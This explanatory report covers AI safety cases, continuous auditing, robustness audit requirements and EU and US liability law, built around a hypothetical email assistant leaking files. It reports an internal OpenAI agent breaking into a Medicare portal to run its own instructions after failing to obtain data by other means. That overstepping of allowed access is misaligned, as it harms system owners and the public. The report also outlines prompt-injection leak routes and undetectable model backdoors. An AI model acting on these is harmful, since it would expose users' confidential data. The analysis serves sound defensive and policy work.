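Suppose version 3.3 lets the assistant send meeting invitations to outsiders. An invitation can carry text, so the list of routes is out of date and no longer supports the design claim. The assistant may still be safe if invitations pass through the gate, but the company no longer has grounds for saying so. Under Bloomfield and Rushby's method, as Barrett and colleagues apply it, an unresolved doubt leaves a claim and every claim above it "unsupported", so the 85% no longer applies.

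A new attack can have the same effect without any change to the product. Say a researcher discovers that the assistant drops the label when it saves text as a note. An attacker's email could make the assistant copy a contract into a note one day and send the note the next. The test claim is then false, although the testers reported their results honestly.

Tests of an old version may provide no evidence about a new one. Bloomfield and Rushby describe engineers who validated their testing tool on the previous version of a system before the requirements changed slightly. Unless the engineers know which parts the change affects, the old validation doesn't count. A good design reduces the amount of evidence that has to be replaced. Because the gate treats the language model as untrusted, the design claim still holds when the model changes, and the company only has to repeat the attacks.

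### Continuous auditing

ETSI's technical specification *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (January 2026) describes how to keep such evidence current. A traditional audit examines a system at one point in time. Under ETSI's method, the provider turns each requirement into a measurement with a threshold and a frequency. Software then takes the measurements, compares them with the thresholds and reports the result. A system that meets the thresholds receives a conformity status, which is revised or withdrawn if the system fails to meet them.

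Some checks are planned, such as regular reviews and the check required after every deployment of a new model. Others are triggered by events, such as a drop in performance or a security anomaly. Providers can run the process themselves or give an outside auditor access to the results. ETSI presents the method as a way to fulfil the AI Act's aims but acknowledges that the Act does not prescribe it.

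In one of ETSI's two worked examples, a model forecasts a shop's sales. An index measuring how far current data have drifted from the training data reaches 0.27, above the limit of 0.20. The system temporarily loses its conformity status, and the provider has about a week to retrain the model.

The other example is closer to the email assistant. An AI system summarises customers' support tickets and drafts replies, and a scanner checks its outputs and logs for personal data every week and after each deployment. The limit is 0.5% of outputs and log entries, partly because scanners raise false alarms, and the system passes with 0.3%. That limit may be reasonable for accidental leaks, but like the Chinese pass marks, it would be far too lenient under attack. The scanner also looks for things like names and phone numbers, so it could miss a leaked contract summary that contains none.

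Automatic measurements catch only what somebody thought to measure. Barrett and colleagues describe a related problem with the hacking template, which relies on monitoring to catch new kinds of attack even though nobody can be sure of detecting them. The email assistant's owner therefore also needs triggers from outside its own logs, such as news of attacks on similar products.

| Event | Claim in doubt | Response |
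|---|---|---|
| The assistant gets a new tool or permission | Design | Check every route out before switching it on |
| The supplier replaces the language model | Tests | Repeat the attacks on the new version |
| Researchers publish an attack on a similar product | Tests, perhaps design | Try the attack within days, and restrict outgoing mail until then |
| The hourly comparison fails or stops | Monitoring | Block outgoing mail until someone has identified the version |
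| An employee suspects a leak | All of them | Start the incident plan |

The incident plan should begin with cutting off the assistant's access to the mail server and saving the logs. Investigators can then find the route the file took, and the developer can close it and have the repaired version attacked again. The company also has to correct the safety case by working out which claim was false and why nobody had listed a doubt about it, or it may miss the next route for the same reason.

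### What should a robustness audit cover?

In October 2026, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, published a review of what such audits need. They screened 2,890 records from 2019 to early 2026, kept 74 studies and drew 43 requirements from them. They then asked 128 researchers and practitioners to rate each one. About 81% of the ratings expressed agreement, and no requirement fell below 71%. Two respondents pointed out that the list ignored components from other companies, so the final version has 44 requirements. These are the ones that bear most directly on the email assistant:

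- **Scope.** The audit should state the exact claim, where the system ends, which disturbances and failures it covers, and what it leaves out and why.
- **Independence.** Reviewers should be free of conflicts of interest and have enough access for the claim they are judging.
- **Outside components.** Auditors should identify the models, data and services that the system depends on, and say how limited access to them weakens the conclusion. If the company rents its language model, this applies to the most important component.
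- **Reassessment.** Auditors should look again at planned intervals and after important changes, including newly discovered attacks.
- **Monitoring and logs.** Records should allow an investigator to reconstruct what the system received, what it produced and which version was running.
- **Residual risk.** The report should describe the risks that remain as well as the findings.

The list is a sensible way to check whether an audit has left anything out, but the survey is weak evidence that following it works. Of the respondents, 57% were aged 18 to 24, and 40% had less than a year's experience of assessing or auditing robustness. The literature search required terms such as "interview" or "survey", so it may have missed technical work on attacks. Owotogbe and colleagues acknowledge these limits and have not yet tried the requirements in a real audit. Independent review had one of the lower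 levels of agreement, at 76%, although it is the main protection against the best-known weakness of safety cases.

### Paper safety

People who write a safety case are trying to show that a system is safe, so they tend to look for evidence that it is. In September 2006 a British military patrol aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Its manufacturer had recently drawn up a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in 2009 that a careful safety case would have revealed the fire risk and prevented the loss. But those involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, since it had flown for some 30 years, and the work became a paperwork exercise that left about 40% of the listed hazards open.

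One accident cannot show how often this happens, but engineers know the pattern well enough to call it "paper safety". Haddon-Cave proposed "risk cases" instead, to direct attention to what could go wrong. The Ministry of Defence considered and rejected the idea, according to Feakins and colleagues. They also report that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has criticised safety cases for their effect on how developers think, and would prefer them to concentrate on collecting evidence. The email assistant's developer faces the same temptation as the Nimrod's engineers. After a year without a known leak, the developer could easily treat the safety case as a formality, even though a successful thief may leave no sign.

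Defenders of safety cases reply that the people who write a safety case should have to look for evidence against it. Bloomfield and Rushby consider competent outside reviewers a good defence, but note that reviewers usually arrive late, when changes are expensive. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want writers to record doubts from the start, and how each was resolved. They also suggest that a different team write a countercase, an argument that the top claim is false. For the assistant, that team would try to show that an outsider can get a confidential file out. Like an attacker, the team needs only one route, and it might ask whether the gate checks calendar entry titles or shared file names. Barrett and colleagues likewise recommend challengers from outside the company whose explicit task is to find flaws in the argument.

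This is a good answer to confirmation bias in principle, but there is little evidence yet of how well it works. In 2020 Bloomfield and Rushby reported some success in training engineers with their ideas, but left the value of countercases for later evaluation. Outsiders who don't know the system can raise irrelevant objections, while colleagues who know it well may share its developers' blind spots. As with red teams, planted flaws, such as a route left off the list, can show how good the challengers are.

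## Who is answerable when the promise is not kept?

If the reviewers of a safety case miss a flaw and an attacker exploits it, somebody has to bear the loss. No general legal rule binds a developer to the claims in its safety case. The law does impose liability for narrower failings, such as breaching a statutory duty, selling a defective product, misleading customers or breaking a contract. A regulator or an injured person must prove different things for each, and some losses fall outside all of them.

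### Fines under the AI Act

Article 16 of the AI Act makes providers responsible for making sure their high-risk systems meet Article 15's requirements on robustness and cybersecurity. Owotogbe and colleagues note that the fine for a breach can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A provider with a turnover of €2 billion therefore risks a fine of up to €60 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two figures, so a start-up with a turnover of €4 million would pay at most €120,000.

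The authority has to show that the provider broke a duty, but not that anyone was harmed. Harm does not prove a breach, because Article 15 does not require complete protection. The amended penalty rules, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*, list factors that authorities should consider when they set a fine, including negligence, the provider's technical and organisational measures, and whether the provider itself reported the infringement. A provider that tested its classifier against a written threat model and reported the infringement quickly should therefore get a smaller fine than one that did neither.

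Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model only if the provider acted intentionally or negligently, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. For other systems, the Act lists negligence only as one of many factors in deciding on a fine. But in 2023 the EU's Court of Justice read a similar list in data-protection law as allowing fines only where there was at least negligence, and it may read the AI Act the same way.

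Since July 2026 the EU's AI Office has been the only enforcer for most AI systems whose provider also makes the underlying general-purpose model. Medical devices are among the exceptions. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) compares the Office's new powers to those of competition regulators. The Office can inspect premises, and it can charge a company up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it ignores an order.

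The Office can also end an investigation by making a provider's commitments binding, which may be the Act's best tool for enforcing a specific promise. If a provider commits to blocking mail to unapproved recipients and then fails, the Office can fine it without first establishing what an "appropriate" level of security is. The fines go into the EU budget, so the people whose data leaked get nothing from them.

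### Compensation without proof of fault

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) gives people a right to compensation for damage caused by a defective product, even if the manufacturer took all reasonable care. It covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. According to the recitals in the adopted text, the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), software is a product even when customers only reach it through the cloud, and providers of AI systems count as manufacturers. A company that sells somebody else's system under its own name also counts as a manufacturer. Older products stay under the 1985 rules until a substantial modification, which can be a software update, makes them count as new products.

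A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements, and a vulnerability can be a defect. Suppose a dishonest insider alters a stored scan, the chest-scan classifier misses the tumour, and the patient's cancer spreads. If the classifier was defective, the insider's crime does not reduce what the vendor owes the patient. So the dispute would be about whether the public is entitled to expect a classifier to withstand such an alteration.

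Courts also consider how a manufacturer presents its product, so a vendor that advertises resistance to 1% pixel changes will find it hard to argue that nobody could expect that resistance. Small print excluding attacks by dishonest insiders may not protect the vendor, since under the recitals a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

Manufacturers also remain liable for defects that arise after the sale from software under their control. This includes damage that results from a missing security update, although the directive does not oblige them to provide updates. If the hospital never installs an available update, the vendor may escape liability for the resulting damage.

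#### Who has to prove what

The patient must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Few patients could do this for a neural network, so courts must presume a defect in some situations:

- The vendor fails to hand over relevant evidence after the patient has made a plausible case.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage. From August 2028 this could include Article 15. The absence of logs that the law requires also counts.
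- The product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
- Technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the patient shows that a defect is likely.

In the last situation the court can also presume the causal link, and the patient does not have to explain how the AI system works. The vendor can rebut every presumption, and test reports, certificates and logs can help it do so. The threshold for the presumption varies between countries. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) points out that the Swedish and Finnish drafts drop the word "excessive", which makes the presumption easier to obtain.

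#### Defects that nobody could have discovered

Under the development-risk defence, a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible, so a manufacturer cannot use this defence merely because its own engineers had not read the literature.

A new attack does not automatically qualify for the defence. Researchers have known for years that language models follow instructions hidden in documents, and a court could decide that this general weakness is the defect, even though the exact wording of a malicious email may be new. The recitals also refer to knowledge during the whole period in which the manufacturer controls the product. For software that receives updates, that period continues after the sale, so the defence becomes much weaker once somebody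 publishes the attack.

The defence fits the undetectable backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues much better. A vendor that unknowingly built on a pre-trained model with such a backdoor could cite the proof that nobody without the secret key can find it. The patient could still sue the dishonest supplier, if anyone can identify that supplier and it has the money to pay damages.

Countries may restrict the defence or drop it. Finland is dropping it, while Germany is keeping it for everything except genetically engineered products. A patient could therefore win a case in Finland but lose the same case in Germany.

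Some countries will not finish their national laws in time. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* lists Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as having finished theirs. Austria and Bulgaria had only drafts in late November 2026, according to Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026), and the Bulgarian draft would apply retroactively if parliament passed it after the deadline.

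#### Losses outside the directive

Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. They cannot claim for property used exclusively for work or for any data used for work. Under the recitals, a data leak is different from the destruction of data, and pure financial loss or an invasion of privacy does not trigger liability by itself. The patient with the missed tumour is therefore well protected, while a company whose email assistant leaks its files has no claim.

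### Approval before sale

Under product liability, the injured person has to start the case. Section 524B of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, in force since March 2023, requires manufacturers to address security before they can sell certain medical devices. It covers devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. The manufacturer must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it has processes providing "reasonable assurance" that the device and related systems are cybersecure. It must also submit a plan for dealing with vulnerabilities found later and a list of the software components.

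The FDA can reject an application that lacks these. A manufacturer breaks the law if it stops maintaining its processes or supplying patches after the sale. A successful attack is not in itself a violation, because the section requires only reasonable assurance and sets no numerical threshold.

Regulatory approval can make it harder for injured patients to get compensation. In 2008 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Riegel v. Medtronic* that the full approval procedure for the riskiest medical devices blocks most damages claims under state law. Software that sorts medical scans usually reaches the market through a less demanding procedure, which compares it with an existing device and leaves most such claims open.

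### When a developer's own words become duties

Several US states require developers of frontier models to publish safety commitments and then hold them to those commitments, rather than defining how safe a model must be. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, comply with it, and not make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation and only has to compare the developer's conduct with its own framework.

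New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), an article by The Paypers, the law applies to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. New York's fines are up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

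This approach avoids the problem of writing a threshold into law, but it rewards vague promises. A commitment to "consider" outside tests is much harder to break than a commitment to two weeks of adaptive attack before each release. The Illinois auditors may make vague promises more embarrassing, because they will have to report on what there was to check.

Deception law works similarly and covers far more companies. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a claim that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice, without proving that the company meant to deceive or that anyone lost money. Companies must also have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it, so a vendor that advertises an assistant as "immune to prompt injection" without testing it risks FTC action even if no attack ever succeeds.

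In 2024 the FTC used this power against Evolv, which had made exaggerated claims about its AI scanners for detecting weapons at school entrances. One scanner had missed a seven-inch knife that was later used in a stabbing. The settlement barred Evolv from making unsupported claims and let some schools cancel their contracts.

The FTC is investigating whether Anthropic and OpenAI violated consumer protection law, according to *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026). The agency has reportedly asked for documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. An investigation does not establish wrongdoing, and even if the FTC found a violation, a first offence usually leads to an order to change conduct. A 2021 Supreme Court ruling also made it harder for the agency to recover money for consumers.

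A company that honestly reports what share of attacks succeeded against its model, and under what conditions, has a good defence against a charge of deception, because it has told customers that some attacks will get through.

### What the contract takes back

A vendor may advertise a product as secure, but its terms of use often offer the product "as is", without any warranty, and limit damages to what the customer recently paid. Such clauses are generally valid between businesses, although many courts refuse to apply them to deliberate or grossly negligent harm. A company that pays €30 a month for each of 200 employees to use an email assistant spends €72,000 a year. If a leak costs the company €5 million and the terms limit damages to a year's fees, the vendor owes at most €72,000, or about 1.4% of the loss.

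Agents that spend money raise the same issue. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear its AI agent's losses. The new directive invalidates any clause that limits a manufacturer's liability to an injured person, but it does not help these customers because it does not cover lost money.

Vendors can reasonably argue for such limits, because one flaw can hit thousands of customers on the same day, and a vendor that had promised to cover every loss would go bankrupt and pay most of them nothing. But a contract can also include a narrower promise. For example, the vendor could warrant that no email from an outsider can make version 3.2 send a labelled file to an unapproved address, and agree to pay up to €1 million if one does. A buyer with enough bargaining power can ask for this, and a refusal would show how much the vendor trusts its own safety case.

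### What reporting duties are for

On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament. The internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, the agent found a way to run its own instructions on the Medicare server. It read parts of program files and settings and created a small test file.

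OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. When Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach in September, he said that no personal information was believed to have been accessed at that stage (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that Albanese criticised OpenAI's response.

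The harm was small, but the portal's operators did not know about the weakness for almost three months, and anyone else could have found and used it. A reporting duty exists mainly so that the victim can fix the weakness. It also lets authorities warn others who use the same software and see whether incidents are becoming more frequent.

A reporting deadline would have shortened only part of the delay. OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice the incident, which its security team had recorded by 12 August after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. Another 29 days passed before OpenAI told the Australian agency. A 72-hour limit starting on 12 August would have brought the warning forward by almost four weeks. Such limits usually start when a company discovers an incident, so only better monitoring could have shortened the time OpenAI took to notice.

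The rest of the delay was on the Australian side. OpenAI wrote to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where the email sat for almost 36 hours. Nine days passed before the news reached the prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute. So a reporting law also has to name a recipient who is on duty and knows whom to call.

A law that requires incident reporting also has to define incidents well. California's SB 53 mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, which it sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The Medicare breach would probably not have qualified, although it is the kind of early warning a regulator would want. Australia's government plans its own AI safety law for 2027.

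### One leak, seven routes

Suppose that in 2027 an outsider sends an email that makes a European company's AI assistant leak a spreadsheet, through an attack nobody has seen before. The spreadsheet contains the price the company is willing to pay in a merger and the sick leave of 400 employees. A rival learns the price, and the company loses €5 million. The assistant's vendor rents its language model from a large US developer.

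| Route | What someone has to show | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act fine | The vendor broke a duty that applies to this assistant | None, because an ordinary office assistant is not high-risk |
| Product liability | A defect caused injury, or damage to private property or data | Nothing for the leak or the merger; perhaps a claim if an employee suffers a recognised psychological injury |
| Section 524B | The device lacks the required cybersecurity measures | None, because the assistant is not a medical device |
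| US state laws on frontier models | The model's developer broke its own framework or failed to report a critical incident | Probably none, because one leak is far from a catastrophe |
| Deception law | The vendor made a misleading claim about security | Depends on the advertisement |
| Data-protection law | A leak of personal data occurred; the employer must then prove that its security was appropriate | Possible compensation for employees and a fine for the employer |
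| Contract | The vendor broke a warranty | At most a year's fees under standard terms |

Showing that an attack was new helps some defendants more than others, depending on what they claimed. If a vendor advertised protection against "all attacks", the claim was false even if the attack was new, whereas a vendor that only published accurate test results misled nobody.

Under EU data-protection law, the employer usually has to notify the authority within 72 hours of learning about the leak. The Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that the organisation responsible for the data has to prove its security was adequate. The leak alone does not prove that it was inadequate, but the organisation cannot escape liability just because criminals caused the leak. An employer that had kept health records out of the assistant's reach as far as possible could make a good case. An employer that had given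 the assistant access to every folder would struggle, because it could have known this was dangerous without foreseeing this particular attack.

None of these routes is likely to recover the €5 million. The company could pursue the attacker, if it can find them, or the rival, if it can prove the rival knew where the price came from. Otherwise the company bears the loss, unless it negotiated a better warranty or bought insurance beforehand. Buyers therefore have a strong reason to restrict what an assistant is permitted to do.

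### Should liability depend on fault?

Strict liability is liability without proof of fault. In the recitals of its directive, the European Union describes it as the "sole means" of fairly sharing the risks of modern production. The patient with the missed tumour did not choose the classifier and cannot inspect it, while the vendor can improve it, buy insurance and include the cost in the price. Strict liability also suits a field where nobody can say what level of robustness is "appropriate". A vendor that must pay for the damage from attacks has a reason to look for cheap improvements that no standard requires.

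Opponents worry that liability makes vendors secretive. A published list of attacks that still work helps hospitals protect themselves, but it also gives every claimant evidence of a defect. The directive removes part of the incentive to hide flaws. Courts presume a defect if a vendor withholds evidence, and a vendor that avoids looking for flaws cannot plead ignorance of those that others could have found. But these rules only matter once somebody has sued, and until then a vendor may still prefer to fix a flaw without telling anyone. The AI Act's fines are better designed, because authorities setting them must consider whether the provider came forward. Lawmakers could give similar credit in liability law, for example by barring claimants from using a prompt incident report as evidence of a defect, though they would still have to let patients prove the same facts in other ways.

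The other objection is that strict liability may keep useful products off the market. If a classifier catches 50 tumours that radiologists would have missed, its vendor receives only the ordinary price, but may owe damages to two patients whose tumours an attacker hid. A small vendor could decide that the risk is not worth taking. The objection is weaker than it seems, because the patients still have to establish a defect, with or without a presumption, and a product is not defective just because a better one exists. Uncertainty about what courts will expect may deter vendors more than strict liability does. Faegre Drinker describes a March 2026 meeting at which business leaders and lawyers warned that inconsistent national rules would increase litigation.

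Evidence on either effect is scarce because no court has yet applied the new rules to an AI system. The Commission must evaluate the rules by December 2030, including whether manufacturers can get insurance.

Politicians are still arguing about whether to go further. In early 2025 the Commission withdrew a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove fault in claims over harm caused by AI, including some kinds of harm that product liability leaves out. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Italian member of the European Parliament Brando Benifei discusses the gaps this left and how hard it is to assign responsibility among the companies that build and use a system. Recent incidents with agents, some of them during testing, have revived the debate. The Medicare agent shows why it matters whether an incident happens during testing.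 A developer can argue that an internal agent was never placed on the market, which is a complete defence under the Product Liability Directive if the agent was not put into service in the EU either.

*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Parliament's centrist groups are divided over new liability rules. A Green member rejected the idea that such rules would hold back innovation: "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." The comparison works for the missed tumour but less well for the leaked spreadsheet, because an exploding charger has usually not been attacked by someone looking for its weakest point, and the company that bought the assistant decided which files it could open.
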